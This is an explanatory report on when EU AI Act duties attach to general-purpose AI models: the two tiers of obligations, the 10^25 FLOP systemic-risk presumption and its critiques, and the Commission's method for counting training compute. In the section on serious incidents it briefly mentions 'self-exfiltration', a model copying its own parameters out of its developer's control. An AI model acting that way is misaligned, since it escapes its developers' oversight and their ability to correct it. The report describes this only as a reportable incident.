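# When regulatory duties attach to frontier AI models: thresholds, timing and reclassification

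## The two tiers of duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, the finished products people and organisations use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the models inside those products. A single model can be used in thousands of products from other companies, which depend on its developer to know what it can do and where it fails.

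Chapter V has two tiers of duties. The lower tier requires documentation and transparency from the developers of all general-purpose AI models. The upper tier adds safety duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce both tiers, which it does through its AI Office.

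### Which models and which developers

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

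A developer cannot check any of this against a number, so in July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set an "indicative criterion" with two parts. Training the model must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute, the total of those operations, because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It emphasized language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

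The Guidelines illustrate the criterion with two models that can generate text and were each trained using 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^23 FLOP figure. The first was trained on a broad range of text from the internet, which suggests wide abilities, so it is probably a general-purpose AI model. The second only transcribes speech, and the Commission excludes it because this is a single narrow task. A model trained using less than 10^23 FLOP is still in scope if it is general.

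The consultation draft proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the figure because several of its reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final annex discusses eight unnamed models, most with between one and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Their training compute runs from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model at the bottom of that range falls below the compute criterion, but it has 3.8 billion parameters, and recital 98 of the Act (one of the explanatory passages before the articles) treats a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as a sign of generality. The developer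 of such a model would therefore be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone.

The lower tier is broad even at the higher figure. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Some of these models may not be on sale in the EU.

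The duties fall on the model's provider. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This includes supplying it as a download, through a programming interface or through a chatbot on a website. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider.

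A company that builds on someone else's model usually does not become a provider. The European Commission considers it one only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, specifically whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expected few modifications to reach that level when it wrote the rule.

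Under recital 97, the duties do not apply to a developer that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so their developers cannot safely assume that internal use exempts them.

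Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the same rule in the text as amended in July 2026. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

When a model passes through a supply chain, its licence can determine which company counts as the provider and answers to the AI Office. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and launches the app in France. The European Commission treats the model as being on the EU market from that launch and the American developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the app's maker becomes the provider instead and takes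 on the duties.

### The lower tier: Article 53

Under Article 53, every provider has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and provide it to the authorities on request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. And it must publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

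According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for the authorities includes details of the model's architecture, its training data, and the computing resources and energy used to develop it. The documentation for downstream companies includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the software and infrastructure a buyer needs. Providers must send this second set without waiting for a request.

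Article 53 does not require a provider to make its model safer, which is the main difference from the upper tier. A provider could accurately document a serious weakness, leave it unfixed, and still meet all four duties. Other parts of the Act may still apply to products that use the model.

### The upper tier: systemic risk and Article 55

The upper tier depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three elements. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. High-impact capabilities are those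 that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower-tier figure. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It adds that these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

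Some legal scholars think the Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) question why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since much weaker ones can cause it too. They compare the Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk usually means failures that cascade between institutions, regardless of any single institution's properties. The recital's reference to discriminatory content supports their case, because models well below the frontier can also produce it. However, a tier meant for dangers that appear first in the strongest models has to exclude weaker models at some point, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The objection is strongest when a modest model is used almost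 everywhere. The Act partly addresses that case by letting the Commission designate models based on their impact as well as their capabilities, though Hacker and colleagues think the criteria remain too closely tied to the most advanced models.

A provider in the upper tier owes everything in the lower one and, under Article 55, four things more:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document the results.
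- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- It must keep the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequately secure against attack.

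The duty to report serious incidents needed some interpretation because the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems. The term covers a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The Guidelines count as such breaches the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

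Article 55 does not specify particular tests or set a level of acceptable risk. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 8 of the Code, for example, concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, published more than a year after the Code, is devoted to this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist.

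The AI Office already supervises the two tiers differently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions on Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

### Open-source models that enter the upper tier

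In the lower tier, developers who release a model openly need not prepare either set of documentation, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect an open model. But inspecting a model does not show what went into its training, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, do not qualify. The developer also may not make money from access to the model. The European Commission considers this condition broken if the model is available only on the developer's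 own website and that site carries paid advertising.

All of this relief ends when the model becomes a systemic-risk model, however generous the licence.

| Duty | Open-source model in the lower tier | Other model in the lower tier | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | No | Yes | Yes |
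| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| The four duties of Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Entering the systemic-risk tier is a bigger step for an open-source developer than for a company that already keeps full documentation. The cybersecurity duty also fits open release badly. The European Commission justifies this duty partly by the risk of theft and misuse, but anyone can download an open model's parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Article 55 makes no exception for open models. An open-source developer therefore probably has to do most of its safety work before release.

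### Which texts are binding

The Act is binding law. Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the Commission's consolidated text of Article 53 shows no changes to the lower-tier duties.

Article 53 allows the Commission to amend the annexes that list what the documentation must contain. It does this through delegated acts, which are binding measures that change or supplement non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Providers could therefore face new documentation requirements without new legislation.

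The Guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls them a de facto standard for compliance. That is fair as advice to a company that wants to avoid enforcement action. In a legal dispute, however, it would matter that the 10^25 figure is in Article 51 of the Act while the 10^23 figure appears only in the Guidelines. A provider that disagrees with the lower figure can argue directly from the definition in Article 3.

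The Code of Practice is voluntary. For providers that sign it, the European Commission concentrates on checking whether they keep to it, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and it warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. Only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that, and the Code is meant to fill in until they exist.

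Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject any reading in the Guidelines, including the 10^23 criterion.

Any law that reserves extra duties for the most capable models must address several questions. What triggers the duties, and can a developer tell in advance that its model will meet the trigger? Do the duties start during training, at release, or only after an official decision? How can a developer object, and must it comply while the objection is pending? Who can revise the trigger as the technology changes?

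## Why training compute draws the line, and how well it works

Article 51 of the AI Act sets out which general-purpose AI models enter the upper tier. The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but its provider can challenge that presumption.

### What Article 51 tests

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it enters automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it enters when the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include factors other than compute.

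Article 51(2) contains the compute presumption. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web version of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to any of these rules.

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so its provider must produce evidence that it is not among the most advanced. Below that threshold there is no presumption, but a model can still fall into the tier. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models in the world would have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1)(a) would cover it without any decision by the European Commission. The Commission confirms in its Guidelines that classification applies from the moment a model meets either condition. But the Guidelines leave the choice of tools and benchmarks to future delegated acts, so a provider below the threshold has no official test to run.

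The legal standard of "most advanced" also rises each time a developer releases a better model, but the figure of 10^25 stays the same until the European Commission amends it. In paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the Commission says it expects the standard to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

The largest training runs already far exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the threshold. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would use about 2% of Grok 4's compute, yet the Act would still presume that it is among the most capable models. Paragraph 39 of the Guidelines softens this, because the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when a provider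 contests its classification. A provider whose model is just over the threshold therefore has a better chance than one whose model is far above it, although Article 51(2) itself makes no such distinction.

The standard is also somewhat uncertain. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this would cover only models level with the leader, perhaps two or three at a time. The Commission instead asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models". That group is wider, but the Guidelines do not specify how far behind the leader a model can be and still qualify.

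### Where 10^25 came from

The upper tier was added late. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the law was originally built around AI systems and their uses. When ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for models, with compute thresholds to sort the models. Parliament and the Council reached final agreement in December 2023.

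Two months earlier, the Biden administration had issued Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold, 10^25, is a tenth of that. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of model-focused policies, calls the American number arbitrary. The AI Act does not explain its number either. Recital 111 explains only why the Act measures compute, which it calls a relevant approximation of capability.

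The threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably reflects where the frontier was in 2023. GPT-4 was the first model trained at this scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By the end of 2023 only a few others had reached it, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25. The threshold therefore separated the few leading models from the rest. Nothing in the Act suggests that the negotiators had evidence of danger beginning at that amount of compute.

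### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written when the American order was still in force, gives the most systematic defence of such thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers spend more compute on training it. Fewer errors tend to mean better performance on real tasks. More capable models are more dangerous if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accept that the link weakens at each step, and describe compute as a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

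Their stronger arguments are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test capabilities only once a model exists. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 chips running for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer would not assemble that much hardware by accident. A company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers.

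Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that compute should work as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige its developer to investigate the risks. The results of that investigation, not the amount of compute, should determine which safety measures the developer must take. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to apply from the start, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

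They judged the AI Act mostly in line with this. That seems right for most of Article 55, where mitigations depend on the results of the provider's own evaluations. The cybersecurity duty fits less well because it applies regardless of those results.

Heim returned to the subject a year later in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Heim and his colleagues still consider compute the best available measure before a model's release. However, they report that capabilities now correlate less closely with pre-training compute (the compute used in the large initial training run), because developers gain more than before from later stages of training and from extra computation when a model is in use. They therefore recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and advise against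 using it to track a particular level of capability over time.

### Where compute fails as a proxy

**Better algorithms** let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If those rates held for the three years since the negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 149. A developer could then match a 2023 model of 10^25 FLOP with about 7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP today. The bottom of that range is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose AI models.

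Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a recent example. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company focused on efficiency because it could not simply buy more compute, according to Fortune (2026), which described K3 as roughly comparable to Anthropic's Fable. But Bank of America analysts, whom Tom's Hardware also cited, saw K3 as evidence that large-scale pre-training can still bring big improvements when combined with better design.

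The seriousness of this objection depends on what the upper tier is for. If it is meant to supervise whichever models are currently the most advanced, better algorithms are a limited problem, because a model with the abilities of GPT-4 is no longer near the frontier and need not be covered. If it is meant to supervise every model that can do some particular dangerous thing, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the problem is severe, because that ability stays dangerous however far the frontier moves, and developers can produce it with less compute each year. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the aim of supervising the frontier, but many of the risks that people cite to justify the tier come from particular dangerous abilities.

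**Compute at the time of use.** Some models improve their answers by reasoning at length or making many attempts, which takes computation that is not part of training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU and American thresholds ignore this computation, and suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Epoch AI's methods provide indirect evidence for the general point. Epoch usually estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's benchmark scores, but it did not do this for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, because the extra computation makes their scores a poor guide to their training.

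However, Epoch AI also thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model already over the threshold, so the EU rules would cover both anyway. The gap matters more for smaller models such as o1-mini and o4-mini, which reason in the same way but fall below 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. Meyers and colleagues argue that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make training compute a poor guide to risk, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Their paper was published by a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Both companies have an interest in how the EU regulates models. The technical point does not depend on this paper alone, since Erben and colleagues also list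 distillation among the techniques that complicate the compute count. The counting rules determine how much of the larger model's compute a provider must include.

**Deliberate avoidance.** Heim and Koessler considered a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos are less confident. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four ways to get strong capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and relying on unusually heavy computation at the time of use. The EU partly addresses fine-tuning by including it in the total under recital 111. The American order did not specify whether it counted. Heavy computation at the time of use is the hardest to address by changing what counts toward the threshold,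 since it may require no additional training.

A model trained only on biological data could be dangerous at a fraction of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI found no models above that threshold in biology, audio generation or game-playing. But lowering the threshold would not bring many narrow models into the upper tier, because Chapter V excludes single-task models at any level of compute. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with part of this risk.

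Some models exceed the threshold without being especially advanced. Epoch AI's list includes Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, each at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Video generators can use a lot of compute but have a much narrower range of abilities than a language model. The Act presumes that all of these models have high-impact capabilities unless their providers show otherwise.

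Outsiders also have trouble checking which side of the threshold a model is on. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based estimates on models whose compute it already knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission is better placed than a research group because it can ask a provider for its records, but it still has to know which providers to ask.

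### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Nine of the estimates are what Epoch AI calls high-precision, and ten are speculative. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. In 2024, developers announced about two new models above the threshold each month.

The list counts a model and its later variants as one model, and it includes models whether or not they are supplied in the EU. The AI Office could therefore supervise more or fewer models than the list counts.

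In May 2025, Epoch AI also forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Its three scenarios differ in how much is invested in the largest training run, how many notable models are released each year and how many models come close to the largest run.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
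| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Every model above 10^26 FLOP also exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25, so these figures are a minimum for the EU. If the median forecast is right, a fixed threshold will cover hundreds of models by 2030, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the group small, because the same forecast expects only about 11 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run by 2030.

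There is little public evidence about models released in 2026, but DeepSeek V4-Pro is one of the few whose training compute outsiders can estimate directly. *DeepSeek V4*, the developer's technical report, gives 49 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) and more than 32 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in pre-training. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the threshold, but 35 trillion tokens would have crossed it, and the estimate leaves out all later training, so the model could be on either side.

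The flagship models of the largest American developers are almost certainly above the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A developer with one million could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, which was the limit of the field in 2023.

### What could replace or supplement compute

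Capability benchmarks are the most obvious alternative, since Article 51 is about capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the line moves as the state of the art advances. Epoch AI's growth rates can be used to estimate roughly where that line would be now. If the largest training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the frontier grows fivefold a year, the leading model of a year ago used about 10^26. Better algorithms would let a developer match it today with between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate assumes that capability follows training compute, but it suggests that the 10^25 threshold is less outdated than the comparison with Grok 4 implies.

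A provider cannot run benchmarks until it has a model, and by then it may be too late to take useful precautions during training. A provider that wants to stay out of the upper tier also has little reason to test its model thoroughly. Epoch AI found no standard benchmarks for the leading image and video models. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer to use capability tests after the compute filter, to decide what a provider must do.

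Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms. This would answer the efficiency objection if anyone could measure those improvements well. Under current estimates, adjusting for three years of progress could multiply the raw count by anything from 6 to 149, which is too wide a range for a legal threshold.

A threshold based on training costs would behave much like one based on compute, because the two rise together. It would go out of date more slowly, because spending on large training runs grows about 2.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about five times for frontier compute. But companies have more freedom in how they assign costs to a project than in how many operations they run. The problem with revenue is that it depends on prices. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output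 tokens and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87, so Moonshot would earn about 17 times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of output. A revenue test is useful for sparing small companies, but it does not measure what a model can do or how widely people use it.

The number of users measures reach more directly. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, already uses it, placing extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They judge whether a risk is systemic by the scale of the harm, whether it affects society collectively, whether it is reversible, and whether it can spread through connected institutions. They don't think high-impact capabilities are enough on their own. On this view, a compute threshold can cover a powerful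 model that hardly anyone uses and miss a smaller one embedded in hospitals, banks and public services.

The argument is convincing for harms that grow with use, such as discrimination in hiring, where one model's errors can affect many employers at once. It is weaker for harms that need only one user. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would threaten society even with very few customers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) covers both kinds of harm. It lists lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among the risks of the most advanced models, and says that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks through their reach.

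User numbers are unknown before a model's release, so they can supplement compute but cannot replace it as the first trigger. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the two to identify the most widely used models, which the Commission could do through its power of designation.

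## How training compute is counted

The AI Act sets its threshold in FLOP but gives no method for counting them, and each provider has to produce its own figure. The European Commission supplied a method in an annex to its non-binding Guidelines.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model in the lower tier, it means only the arithmetic that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it means a wider "cumulative" total that also includes work such as generating training data. A provider near 10^23 FLOP can therefore leave out some items that a provider near 10^25 FLOP has to include.

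### What counts toward 10^25 FLOP

Recital 111 of the Act describes the cumulative total as the computation used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule, based on this description, is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

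Compute is straightforward to count for pre-training and fine-tuning, but less so for synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the data is not public, the provider counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. In the annex's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

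Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then keeps the best trillion. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the trillion it keeps takes only 2.4 × 10^24. The rule also makes no exception for data from outside, so a developer that buys private data generated by another company's closed model has to estimate computation it cannot see.

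Some developers build a model by merging or averaging the weights (parameters) of several earlier models, or start training from existing weights. The total then includes the compute used to produce those earlier weights. The annex does not specify what to do when the merged models share an ancestor. Erben and colleagues would count the shared part once. They would count only the component with the most compute when a developer joins models into a larger one as specialised components. Ten such components of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, whereas the annex seems to require counting 10^26. They accept that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

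Under the annex, a provider can leave out the compute for:

- evaluations, adversarial testing and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what the staff learned
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
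- repeating calculations whose results the chips discarded to save memory.

Excluding evaluations is sensible because counting them would give a provider just below the threshold a reason to test less. The exemption for public synthetic data makes practical sense because a provider may not be able to tell such data from other public material. But the exemption applies regardless of who generated the data, so a developer could apparently publish its own synthetic dataset and subtract the compute used to generate it from the total, though its competitors would then have the data too.

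### The two formulas

The annex describes two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If it uses several kinds of chip, H is the weighted average of their peak rates.

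The second formula starts from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD for training compute, P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One of the annex's sample models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the European Commission counted that as about 10 trillion tokens.

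Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The architecture formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose the developer trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The annex puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. Over 66 days, or about 5.7 million seconds, the hardware formula gives:

16,000 × (5.7 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

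Both results are more than three times the threshold. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its nineteenth day.

The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple architecture formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more, from a detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts.

The two formulas usually agree less well. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Utilisation could easily account for this gap. It typically falls between 20% and 60% for language models, which in the example above would give totals of 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. A provider also has to exclude repeated calculations when measuring utilisation. Some developers save memory by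 running the whole forward pass a second time, which adds about a third to the chips' work but does not count towards the official total.

### The error margin and numerical precision

A provider may use either formula or another method, as long as it believes the true figure is within 30% of the one it reports. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainties. For the model above, a report of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be acceptable if the true figure were between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25.

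The margin makes no difference for that model, because the whole range is above the threshold. It does matter for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Guidelines tie notification to the provider's estimate and do not require the provider to add the margin. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith would therefore probably comply, though it would have to keep monitoring its compute use.

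A free choice of method also lets a provider pick the lower of two defensible figures. Erben and colleagues propose requiring both estimates and averaging them to prevent this, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

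All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. If the developer in the example switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would finish in about 33 days and the total would still be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have to use the chip's 8-bit peak for H, because the 16-bit peak would give half the correct total.

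Erben and colleagues support counting operations equally regardless of precision because, for the same number of operations, higher precision makes a model only slightly better. For experimental models that use one-bit weights, they instead suggest replacing the 6 in the architecture formula with a number as low as 0.16. They derived that number from energy savings, which are not the same as fewer operations, so a provider that relied on it would have trouble defending its figure under the annex.

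### Where providers could dispute the count

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or a reward model scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. The attempts can take far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. They would count both the search and the training, because the moves depended on the state of the program at the time and would have been of little use for training another program.

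The annex does not mention these attempts, though its general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data both suggest that they count. The architecture formula excludes them if D includes only the tokens used for updates, but the hardware formula includes them if the provider counts the chips that ran them. The annex also does not mention the compute used to run a reward model, as opposed to training it.

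These gaps matter more as developers use more compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. With the same split, a model that took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would total 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula 6 × P × D only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example used only 40 billion for each token, counting every parameter would still give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting only the active ones would give 3.6 × 10^24, well under the threshold.

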